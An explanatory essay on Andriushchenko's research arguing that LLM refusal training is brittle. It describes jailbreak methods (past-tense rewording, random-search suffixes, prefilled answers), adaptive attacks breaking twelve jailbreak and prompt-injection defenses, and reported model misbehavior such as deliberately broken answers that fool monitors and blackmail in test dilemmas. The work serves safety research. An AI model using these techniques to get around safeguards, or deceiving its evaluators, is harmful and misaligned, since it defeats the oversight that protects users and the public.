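# Maksym Andriushchenko's view that LLM safety training is fragile and shallow

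## What Andriushchenko claims and what others answer

Maksym Andriushchenko is a machine-learning researcher who received his doctorate in 2024 from EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. He leads the AI Safety and Alignment group at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany. The group started in September 2025, according to Tübingen AI Center's *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen*. He has also helped red-team OpenAI and Anthropic models (attack them with their owners' consent to find weaknesses) and was a chapter lead for the International AI Safety Report 2026, according to his Foresight Institute profile, *Maksym Andriushchenko*.

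Much of Andriushchenko's work since 2024 concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests. He argues that this training works in fewer cases than it seems to, that people who study a particular model can bypass it, and that the usual tests therefore make models look safer than they are. The main responses dispute how much follows from his experiments, without challenging the experiments themselves.

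### Refusals, jailbreaks and how researchers count them

An LLM first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from an enormous body of text. With only that training, it will continue almost anything, including a request for instructions to do harm. Developers then fine-tune the model to refuse harmful requests, either by showing it such requests paired with refusals or by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. They can't write down every wording of every harmful request, so the model has to generalize from a limited set of examples by learning what harmful requests have in common.

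Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about detective novels and trains it never to reveal the murderer. If a reader gets the name by asking for a crossword that has it as an answer, the reader has found a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to help with a request its developers trained it to refuse. If the chatbot refuses even to say who wrote the novel, it has the opposite fault, overrefusal.

Counting jailbreaks takes a judge, a model or rule that decides whether an answer counts as forbidden help. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, write the attacker's task as a search. Given a harmful request $R$, find a prompt $P$ such that

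$$\text{JUDGE}(\text{LLM}(P), R) = \text{YES}.$$

The judge compares the model's answer with the original request $R$, regardless of the prompt $P$. A crossword counts as a jailbreak only if it reveals the murderer. That paper used GPT-4 as its main judge, scoring each answer from 1 to 10 and counting only a 10 as success.

The choice of judge can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used several judges to score one attack on the experimental model R2D2. The success rate was 98% with GPT-4 as the judge and 56% with Meta's Llama-3 70B.

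These percentages are attack success rates, meaning the share of harmful test requests for which at least one of the allowed attempts succeeds. The number of attempts allowed affects the rate as much as the judge does. If each attempt on a request has a 5% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 works is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. The rate also depends on the attacker's access. Some attacks need the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), some need only the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens, and others need only the ability to send text and read the reply.

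Most of Andriushchenko's argument depends on the difference between static and adaptive attacks. A static attack does not change with its target, as when a reader tries the same fifty trick questions on every publisher's chatbot. Andriushchenko and colleagues define adaptive attacks as those "specifically designed to target a given defense". For example, a reader might notice that one chatbot withholds names but describes characters freely, and so ask it what the murderer does for a living. In their experiments, Andriushchenko and colleagues tailored the attack to each model but not to each request.

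A recent test by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, was mostly static. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI ran about 1,500 combinations of mostly public jailbreaks against four leading commercial models. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. An attacker who reads each refusal, adjusts and tries again is harder to defend against.

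### An idea from image recognition

Andriushchenko came to language models from image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. Researchers had known for about a decade that tiny changes can fool them. In the standard set-up, a classifier $f$ labels an image $x$ correctly, and the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that

$$f(x + \delta) \neq f(x), \quad \|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon,$$

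where the bound $\varepsilon$ keeps the change small, typically too small for a person to notice. Andriushchenko, in *AI Safety and Alignment Group*, a set of slides from September 2025, gives the example of a picture that a model labels "cat" with 92% confidence. After a tiny perturbation, the label is "vending machine", with 99% confidence. A few lines later comes the step to language models: "Similarly, LLM safety guardrails are also brittle". The Max Planck Institute for Informatics (2025) carries the abstract of a talk from that February in which he drew the same line between small perturbations in deep learning and jailbreaks.

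Andriushchenko carried methods from his earlier work on image classifiers into his research on LLMs. His doctoral thesis dealt partly with measuring robustness to small input changes, and he said in EPFL's *Can we convince AI to answer harmful requests?* (2024) that it led to the later research on LLMs. In 2020, he and others attacked image classifiers with random search, a trial-and-error method, and the 2024 jailbreak paper uses it to attack chatbots. The paper also applies a lesson about testing from the earlier field. Researchers on image classifiers had learned that a defense can do well against a fixed set of attacks and then fail against one built for it, so they came to expect any serious evaluation to include a tailored attack.

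The parallel is looser for text because sentences have no agreed measure of a small change. With images, $\varepsilon$ defines a small change exactly, the right label stays the same, and researchers can sometimes prove that no change below a certain size will alter the output. Andriushchenko's slides list as an open question what a meaningful guarantee for LLMs would look like. Rewording a question can also change what a good answer is. A question about how something happened in the past, for example, may deserve a historical reply. Someone has to judge the answer to decide whether a refusal has failed, whereas the label "vending machine" is plainly wrong.

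### Three claims of different strength

After finding that a harmful request put into the past tense often got past a model's refusals, Andriushchenko and Flammarion concluded that the usual alignment techniques "can be brittle and do not always generalize as intended". In the same paper, they grant that refusal training "successfully generalizes to many reformulations of harmful prompts" that a model never saw in training, and that it carries over well from one language to another. Andriushchenko's claim is therefore that refusals generalize unevenly, with failures that nobody predicted, which is a little weaker than saying they "generalize poorly". He and Flammarion suggest that past-tense requests get through because they are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the examples used in refusal training. They describe the mechanisms behind such generalization as understudied.

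He is much blunter about attackers who adapt. Andriushchenko and colleagues reported perfect or near-perfect success on 50 harmful requests against the leading models of the day, and wrote that both open-weight models (which anyone can download) and proprietary ones were "completely non-robust" to adversarial attacks. They also call safety alignment "effective in general" in the same paper's introduction. The two statements are compatible because, in the formula above, a model is robust on request $R$ only if *no* prompt within the attacker's reach makes the judge return YES. A model can decline every ordinary phrasing, which is enough for most of its users, and still fail that test because a determined attacker finds a single odd one that works. "Completely" is still a strong word for a result about particular models from 2023 and 2024, some of which the team attacked through features of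 the companies' own interfaces.

In his slides, he goes further on open-weight models, writing that removing their guardrails by fine-tuning is "very easy" and asking whether safety is possible at all in that setting. This is a separate problem from jailbreaks, since someone who can retrain the model doesn't need a clever prompt.

Andriushchenko's demand that evaluations adapt follows from the results on adaptive attacks, and it has become stricter over time. In 2024 he and colleagues warned that even a large suite of static attacks "can still lead to a significant overestimation of robustness", and he told EPFL that testers should use static and adaptive techniques together. He also said that Google DeepMind had used the findings to evaluate its own models. *Claudini* (2026), which he wrote with Alexander Panfilov, Peter Romov and others, describes AI agents that write and improve attack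 algorithms without human help, and argues that such automated attacks should be "the minimum bar for defense evaluation going forward". It adds that if a defense cannot survive them, "its robustness claims are not credible".

That standard is demanding, and it fits best where a defense or a model is public. The attacks in *Claudini* require full access to the model's weights, so a company that keeps its weights secret could reply that no outsider can use them against its product.

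Andriushchenko's own terms for safety training are "brittle" and "non-robust". The two 2024 papers, the 2025 slides and *Claudini* never describe it as "shallow". The phrase "shallow safety alignment" comes from researchers at Princeton, according to Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*. They argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. "Brittle" describes how refusals behave under pressure, while "shallow" offers a reason for it. Refusals would be just as brittle if that reason turned out to be wrong or incomplete.

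Andriushchenko thinks the fragility of safety training matters more as models gain the ability to act. He told EPFL that assistants would soon need access to people's calendars, emails and bank accounts, and that while an agent might rightly delete a file on request, deleting the whole file system would be a catastrophe. He also helped build AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious tasks for such agents. His interests have since widened. On *Maksym Andriushchenko*, a MATS page for people who want to do research under his guidance, he lists the risks of automating AI research first. His priorities there still include new alignment methods and the science of post-training (the stage that includes refusal training), but they do not mention jailbreaks.

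### What others answer

OpenAI and the Princeton group propose better training. On this view, a jailbreak exposes something the model has not yet learned but that developers can teach it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion themselves fixed one model's weakness to past-tense requests by adding past-tense refusals to its training. A model that reasons about the written rules before it answers could also recognize a forbidden request in unfamiliar wording. OpenAI trained its o1 models this way in 2024 and reported substantial gains on its hardest jailbreak tests. The Princeton researchers would instead extend the effect of safety training beyond the opening of an answer. Andriushchenko does not rule any of this out, but in his 2025 slides he still calls robust compliance with a written specification "a key unsolved problem".

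Another answer is that people use products, which have more protection than the model's refusals. OpenAI has acted on this idea with filters that block suspicious requests to its o1 models and, later, a separate model for screening both requests and answers. Companies can also monitor use and ban accounts. An attacker then has to get past every layer, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion themselves note that spotting harmful content in an answer looks easier than foreseeing every way of asking for it. But most of these layers are also machine-learning models. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* cautions that monitoring depends on the quality of the monitor, which attackers can jailbreak too.

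The remaining objection is that a success rate may not measure how much harm a jailbreak enables, and its clearest statement is in Andriushchenko's own papers. A judge can mark an answer as harmful when it is vague, wrong or no better than what a library offers. If many recorded jailbreaks are like that, a rate near 100% is weak evidence of how much more damage anyone could do. Andriushchenko and colleagues concede that even a perfect score from GPT-4 does not always mean the answer would benefit an attacker, though they partly answer the objection by noting that an attacker who gets a thin answer can ask a follow-up question. In a later paper, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the o1 models' answers tended to be less specific, and they ask researchers to judge usefulness more carefully.

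## Does refusal training generalize to requests it has not seen?

Andriushchenko's clearest evidence that refusals generalize unevenly is a 2024 study in which he and Flammarion rewrote requests for instructions as questions about how people did the same thing in the past.

### The past-tense experiment

The requests came from JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories, from malware to harassment. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, reworded each request up to 20 times. The researchers sent the rewordings to the target model as ordinary messages, so an attacker needs only to send text and read the reply. They left out known tricks that would have raised the success rate, because they wanted to expose a gap in generalization and a stronger attack would have obscured it.

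The table gives the success rates, in percent, for the eight main models.

| Model | Direct request (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (Llama-3 70B judge) | Past tense (rule-based judge) | Future tense (GPT-4 judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 27 | 9 | 32 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 25 | 61 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 47 | 73 | 25 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0 | 74 | 51 | 68 | 59 |
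| Phi-3-Mini | 6 | 82 | 41 | 70 | 39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 83 | 66 | 80 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 65 | 73 | 61 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 56 | 79 | 94 |

Llama-3 8B did best, but the researchers gave it standing instructions that encourage refusals, while the other models ran with their default instructions. R2D2 did worst. Its developers had trained it to withstand GCG, an attack that adds an optimized string of characters to a request, but that training evidently did little to protect it against a plain English question.

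The measured success rate varies a good deal with the judge. For past-tense requests, it ranges from 65% to 88% on GPT-4o, and on Llama-3 8B the highest figure is more than three times the lowest. The rule-based judge, which checks for stock phrases of refusal, gave direct requests to GPT-4o mini a 34% success rate, compared with 1% under the GPT-4 judge, so it must have counted many refusals as successes. Allowing 20 attempts per request also gives a judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marked 2% of harmless answers as harmful, independently each time, it would report a success on about a third of requests even if all 20 answers to each were harmless.

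Later work suggests that unreliable judging is a general problem in jailbreak research. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) scored eight attacks on three models and got an average success rate of 68.3%, 26.8% or 20.0%, depending on the judging procedure. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, argue that attacks fill answers with irrelevant text, which misleads the language models used as judges. The exact percentages in the past-tense study therefore deserve little trust. The direction of the effect is much more reliable, since the past tense had a higher success rate than direct requests on all eight models under all three judges.

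Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the past-tense attack with an older one, which used GCG strings that other researchers had optimized on a model called Vicuna. According to the Llama-3 judge, both attacks worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the newer GPT-4o, the GCG strings worked on 1% of requests and the past tense on 65%. They conclude that developers can patch known attacks while their models stay open to new ones. That is probably right, although strings optimized on one model may also transfer less well to models that are less similar to it.

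### Why some requests held out

On GPT-4o, a single past-tense attempt succeeded 57% of the time. Suppose that all requests were equally easy and that attempts were independent. The chance that all 20 attempts on a request fail would then be

$$(1 - 0.57)^{20} \approx 0.00000005,$$

or about one in 20 million. Three attempts would already break 92% of the requests. In fact GPT-4o held out on 12 of the 100 after 20 attempts, so some requests must have been much harder than others. For a request to have an even chance of surviving 20 attempts, each attempt must succeed only about 3.4% of the time.

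An attacker who made more attempts would usually succeed even on requests that hard. If each attempt has a 3.4% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is about 3%. When the researchers allowed 100 attempts per request on a different set of 50 requests, they succeeded on all of them.

For most models, rewriting a request in the past tense worked almost every time for hacking, fraud and economic harm, but noticeably less often for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think that requests in the second group contain more words that can trigger a refusal in any tense. They also found that the attack worked well when general knowledge was enough to answer a request, but less well on very specific requests, such as one for a poem glorifying a particular event.

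Some of the apparent refusals in those categories may be cases in which the rewording changed the task. A question about how people used to write abusive messages calls for a description, not the abusive message that the original request asked for. By contrast, the answer to a question about how people used to commit fraud also serves as instructions.

### Tenses and languages

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's main explanation is that past-tense requests are out-of-distribution, which could also explain why the attack works less well in the future tense. If developers include more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events in the training data, models are trained more on refusing them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also suggest that models treat questions about the past as less harmful than questions about the future. This is sensible in ordinary life, since most people who ask how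 something happened are not about to do it. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because nobody outside the companies knows what most of the training sets contained.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion were puzzled that refusals carry over between languages, since a new language looks like a far bigger change than a different verb tense. They hypothesize that a model represents the same idea similarly in different languages, so training on English also reaches the others, but that it has to represent past and present differently because they mean different things. They cite earlier work for the claim about languages but did not measure how the models they tested represent tenses. Refusals also don't always carry over between languages, as their paper lists less widely used languages among the known cases where refusals have failed.

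### A deep flaw or a missing slice of data

If refusal training fails on past-tense requests because it lacks examples of them, adding examples should help. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 of the requests, each paired with a short refusal, and mixed in ordinary conversations. They tested the fine-tuned model on the other 50 requests and measured how often it refused 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

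| Share of refusals in the mix | Past-tense success (GPT-4 judge) | Overrefusal |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Every run used the same number of refusals and varied only the number of ordinary conversations. The 2% mix had about 19,000 ordinary conversations and the 30% mix about 900, which probably explains why the model trained on the 30% mix refused most harmless requests. With the 2% mix, 27% of the past-tense attacks succeeded against Llama-3 8B, and it refused 19% of the harmless requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo did better on both measures. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more data would improve the trade-off further.

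This looks like a gap in the training data. After training on a few hundred examples, the model refused past-tense requests it had not seen, so it could learn the rule, but its earlier training had not required it to. However, the test covered only new requests in that same form. The study did not check whether the retrained model also did better on other unfamiliar wordings, or whether it now refused harmless questions about history. A developer can fill each gap with little effort once someone has found it, but the number of gaps still to find is unknown.

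Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether fixes generalize more widely. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, including jailbreaks. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for and on models up to 4.7 times larger, which is better than patching one phrasing at a time. However, the agents started from failures that researchers had already described and built public benchmarks for.

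### Shallow alignment

The Princeton-led paper *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, is about a different weakness. Qi and colleagues compared the safety-trained versions of Llama-2 and Gemma with the base versions, which had no safety training. They gave both versions a harmful request $x$ together with the beginning of a harmful answer, $y_{<k}$, and measured how far their predictions for the next token differed:

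$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big).$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two versions make identical predictions. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

The start of an answer strongly affects whether the rest is harmful, because a text that opens with an apology seldom goes on to give instructions. The base version of Llama-2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of test requests. When Qi and colleagues made its answers start with a refusal phrase, the figure fell to 2.1%. When they instead started safety-trained models' answers with the opening of a harmful one, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more of the opening. An attacker can do this only if they can set the start of the answer.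 Anyone can do so with an open-weight model, and Anthropic's interface for Claude also allowed it at the time.

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training examples. People who write example answers don't start helping with a crime and then change their minds halfway, so the model has no examples of recovering. When the researchers added such examples, the models became harder to break with several common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar fix. Training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as a standard method did, and the gain persisted between the 20th and 100th tokens of the answer.

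None of this shows that refusals fail on unfamiliar requests. Qi and colleagues studied what happens after an answer has started badly, while the past-tense attack gets the model to produce the bad start itself. A model could have either weakness without the other. Still, deeper training would help with both, because it gives a model a second chance to stop after it has misjudged a question. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models' internal states mark harmful content more clearly as an answer gets longer, so a model may have the information it needs to stop. It is unclear whether it would stop partway through a reply that reads like a history lesson. The findings of Qi and colleagues support Andriushchenko's broad view that safety training is fragile and explain some of the attacks he has used elsewhere, but they are weak evidence for his claim about generalization.

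### Whether reasoning helps

OpenAI's o1 models were an early test of whether reasoning before answering might help a model refuse requests rephrased in the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found past-tense attack success rates of 84% on o1-mini and 78% on o1-preview using the GPT-4 judge, not much lower than GPT-4o's 88%. Using the Llama-3 judge, the rate was 50% for both o1 models and 65% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's input filters also blocked fewer past-tense requests, on average 27% compared with 78% of direct requests.

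The rates overstate the damage because many of the o1 answers counted as successes were too vague to be much use. For example, some gave general advice on how to write an article when the request was for the article itself. However, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw little change in how often the models refused.

They also noticed that in successful attacks, the published summary of the model's reasoning often acknowledged that the request might be harmful, but the model answered anyway because the question was historical. This doesn't fit well with the idea that past-tense requests get through because they are unfamiliar. In these cases the model had apparently detected the potential harm but given the historical framing too much weight. Training on more past-tense requests might fix this, but it seems more like bad judgment than a failure to recognize the harm.

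Later results confirm that reasoning alone does not solve the problem. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that models trained to reason on harmless mathematics and coding problems can reason themselves out of refusing plainly harmful requests. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models from 0 to 100 on several kinds of safety. On requests disguised in code, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 61, slightly below GPT-4o's 65.

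Newer models did much better on the same test. GPT-5 scored 97 on the encoded requests, and Claude's score rose from 72 for version 3.5 to nearly 100 for version 4.5. Encoded requests were a standard example of refusals failing to generalize, so this is progress on a known weakness. The cause is less clear because the developers changed many things between versions. This kind of attack had been public for years, so they may simply have trained on it.

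There is less direct evidence on the past tense for recent models. Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *PAST2HARM*, found that it still works on leading image generators, particularly when the attacker adjusts the wording after each refusal. For chat models, the nearest comparison is *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which tested persuasive rewordings. They succeeded in 3.00% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% on Claude Fable 5.1. These figures count single attempts, so they are more comparable to GPT-4o's 57% than to its 88%. The study used a different kind of rewording and a stricter standard, counting an attempt as successful only if at least four of five judges agreed. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the leading models of 2026 are much harder to fool with a simple rewording than those of 2024.

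### Teaching the reasons

A more ambitious answer to Andriushchenko is to train a model on the reasons for good behavior, in the hope that this generalizes further than training on examples. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in fictional dilemmas where it could, for instance, blackmail someone to reach its goal. Without the added training, the model misbehaved in 22% of cases.

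They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas much like those in the test. Misbehavior fell only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. They then tried conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and Claude gives advice. These conversations are much less like the test, but training on them achieved the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth of the data. The resulting model also did best on a broader audit of misbehavior. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. When Claude did not rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate was 19%.

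This is the best evidence so far that safety training can generalize well beyond its examples, but it concerns harmful actions that a model chooses for itself. Refusing a harmful request is a different skill, and Kutasov and colleagues did not test rewordings. They also think it is sensible to train directly on a narrow problem, such as a specific jailbreak. By that standard, training GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests in the past tense was the right fix for the past-tense jailbreak. Andriushchenko worries about jailbreaks that nobody has found yet. Teaching a model the reasons for safe behavior is a promising defense against those, but it is untested.

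Researchers at Anthropic still consider the question open. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is close to what Andriushchenko and Flammarion wrote about refusals in 2024, even though Anthropic has put a great deal of work into the alternative.

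## Do defenses survive attackers who adapt to them?

The lesson from image recognition, that a defense can pass a fixed test and still fail against a tailored attack, applies to chatbots too. Suppose the publisher with the detective-novel chatbot trains it to turn down all fifty trick questions that readers share online. Those questions stop working, but a reader who knows about the training can write a fifty-first. In symbols, let $\text{ASR}(a, D)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ against defense $D$. A static test covers a small set $S$ of all the possible attacks $\mathcal{A}$, so

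$$\max_{a \in S} \text{ASR}(a, D) \;\leq\; \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \text{ASR}(a, D).$$

The left side is what the tester measures, and the right side is what a determined attacker could achieve, which can be high even when the measured number is low.

The gap between a defense's benchmark results and its performance against new attacks tends to be widest when its developers already know the test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out that many developers build known attacks into a defense and rely on it to generalize to new ones. They found that defenses with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

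### Attacks tailored to each model

In their 2024 jailbreak paper, Andriushchenko and colleagues built most of their attacks from a handwritten prompt template and a random search that adjusted text added after the request. The search ran for up to 10,000 steps with up to 10 restarts, and it required the model's next-token probabilities. Anthropic did not reveal these for its Claude models, so the researchers either reused attacks they had developed on GPT-4 or wrote the start of Claude's answer themselves.

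The adaptive attacks reached a 100% success rate on most of the models tested, including Llama-3 8B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tailoring the attack to the model made a large difference. On GPT-4o, the standard template never worked, and adding random search barely helped. A template rewritten for GPT-4o worked on 72% of requests, and adding random search raised that to 100%. On Claude 3 Opus, attacks carried over from GPT-4 always failed, but writing the start of the model's answer for it always worked.

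The attacks on GPT-4 Turbo failed on two of the 50 requests, so their success rate was 96%. The 100% success rate for Claude 2.1 is doubtful because GPT-4, the judge, often rated that model's harmless answers as harmful. The researchers also allowed up to 100 restarts when attacking Claude 2.1, which gave the judge many chances to make that mistake. Even an answer that correctly receives the top score may not be useful to an attacker.

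The study mostly tested models without external safeguards. The open-weight models had no outside filters, and the commercial models predate most of the layered safeguards their makers use today.

### R2D2 at 12%

Testing a model with only one attack can be misleading. R2D2's developers trained it against GCG, and in earlier tests by other researchers, GCG succeeded against it only 6% of the time. The best earlier attack, which uses a second language model to rewrite requests, succeeded 61% of the time. Those tests used different requests and a different judge, so the figures are only roughly comparable with later results.

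Andriushchenko and colleagues began with their standard method, which had succeeded on all 50 requests against each Llama-2 model. Against R2D2 it succeeded on six, or 12%. A tester who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that R2D2's training had largely solved the problem. Testing thousands more requests would have narrowed the 95% confidence interval, which is about 6% to 24% with 50 requests, but it would still have measured only the standard method's success rate and not that of an attack adapted to R2D2.

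The researchers suspected that R2D2 had learned to refuse a particular prompt layout, a request followed by odd text. Switching to a different prompt format raised the attack success rate to 90%, and adding random search raised it to 100%. The new format was less effective on models such as Llama-2, so it was well suited to R2D2 rather than a stronger attack in general.

A tester could have avoided the worst of this error by trying several existing methods. One of them had produced the earlier 61%, which was enough to show that R2D2 was weak, although tailoring the attack showed that it was weaker still.

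### What a convincing test needs

Besides tailored attacks, Andriushchenko asks for tests that combine several methods, because he and his colleagues found no single method that worked well on every model. He also wants trustworthy judges and attack records that others can check.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), which Andriushchenko helped build and which supplied the requests for the past-tense study, also serves this purpose. It stores each attack's prompts, the model's answers, the judge's verdicts and the number of queries, so other researchers can check whether the answers were really harmful and try the same prompts on a new defense. The benchmark standardizes how people run defenses but deliberately leaves attacks open, because a proper attack should differ for each defense. It also pairs its 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same topics,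 to identify defenses that refuse any request containing a suspicious keyword.

Publishing working jailbreaks could help people misuse models. Chao and colleagues think the benefits outweigh this risk, partly because developers can train models on the published prompts. Their view is easier to accept for older research models than for a current product that might help someone make a weapon.

To choose a judge, Chao and colleagues compared six candidates with the majority verdict of three human experts on 300 examples. Llama-3 70B agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time and GPT-4 90.3%. The rule-based judge agreed only 56% of the time and marked 64% of the harmless examples as jailbreaks. An early version of Llama Guard, Meta's content-screening model, missed 61% of the real jailbreaks. Even the two best judges wrongly flagged 10% to 12% of harmless examples.

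In a later study, *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026), including Andriushchenko, found that some leading models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound harmful but contain subtle errors that make them useless. These answers fooled every output-based monitor they tested, so judging answers more carefully may not solve the problem. More capable models wrote more convincing fake answers, and the tendency to give them varied unpredictably even among models of the same family.

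Because some models answer harmful requests with plausible but broken instructions, a high attack success rate is weaker evidence of real danger, including in Andriushchenko's own work. Such an answer counts as a successful attack but arguably protects the public. But developers can't count on this protection if nobody can predict which models will provide it, and relying on a model that deceives its users is worrying. Panfilov and colleagues could reliably detect the fake answers with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Outside testers of commercial models usually can't access that activity, so they would need experts to check whether the answers are correct.

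### Twelve defenses, including one of Andriushchenko's

Andriushchenko also co-authored the 2024 paper on circuit breakers, a defense that trains a model so that its internal processing is disrupted when it starts producing harmful content. The defense was meant to work even after an attacker had got past the initial refusal, which would address the weakness that Qi and colleagues call shallow alignment.

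Nasr and colleagues tested circuit breakers and 11 other defenses in October 2025. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not Andriushchenko. For each defense, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. Some attacks used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks, based on a score for each attempt. Others kept the most successful prompts and varied them. The team also used gradients, which require access to a model's internals, and ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

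Some of the defenses target jailbreaks. Others target prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material a model reads, such as an email, to divert it from what its user wants.

| Defense | How it is supposed to work | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text for the model | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside material | Over 95% |
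| RPO | Adds a protective instruction found by optimization | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Disrupts the processing behind harmful answers | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to resist injected instructions | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to resist injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Flag suspicious text with a separate detector | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Flags suspicious text with a separate detector | 71% |
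| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text disrupts a hidden test task | Over 80% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the model's actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, and the benchmarks differ between defenses, so the table doesn't show which defense is best. The comparison with static tests is more informative. A benchmark's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and a rate of 2% against Meta SecAlign. Nasr and colleagues also checked the successful attacks by hand, so judge error is unlikely to explain the results.

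Circuit breakers therefore fail the standard that Andriushchenko recommends. Their failure supports his view of testing, and that view is harder to dismiss as an attacker's bias because circuit breakers are one of his own remedies. The result for MELON also suggests that keeping a defense's design secret offers limited protection. Attackers succeeded about three quarters of the time without knowing the design, and more often when they knew it.

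The test favored the attacker in other ways. Nasr and colleagues allowed large amounts of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could fail at all. They would not call a defense secure if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in a day. When testing the detectors, they also let the attacker see each detector's confidence score, which a company can hide. They mainly tested defenses one at a time. They report that combining detectors did not stop their attacks, but most of those detectors were small classifiers, and the experiment did not include all the safeguards a large company puts around its best model.

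Human attackers were stronger than the automated ones. On a selected group of defenses and tasks, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. Automated attacks have since improved. In *Claudini*, attack algorithms written by AI agents outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

### What layered safeguards add

FAR.AI's test of commercial models in July 2026 provides the best case for layered safeguards. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) sent their attacks through the companies' own interfaces, so they tested the whole system customers use, including any filters and monitors around the model. They broke common jailbreaks into 67 components and recombined these at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The 360 harmful requests covered cyberattacks and chemical,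 biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of these domains.

| System | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
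| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Breaking Grok for cyberattacks alone cost about $24, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). All the cost estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

The differences are too large to be due to chance. Timm and colleagues attribute the two strong results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen requests and answers, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced several layers with ChatGPT Agent that July. The explanation is plausible, but the test could not distinguish the effect of the filters from that of better refusal training, because an outsider sees only the system's final response.

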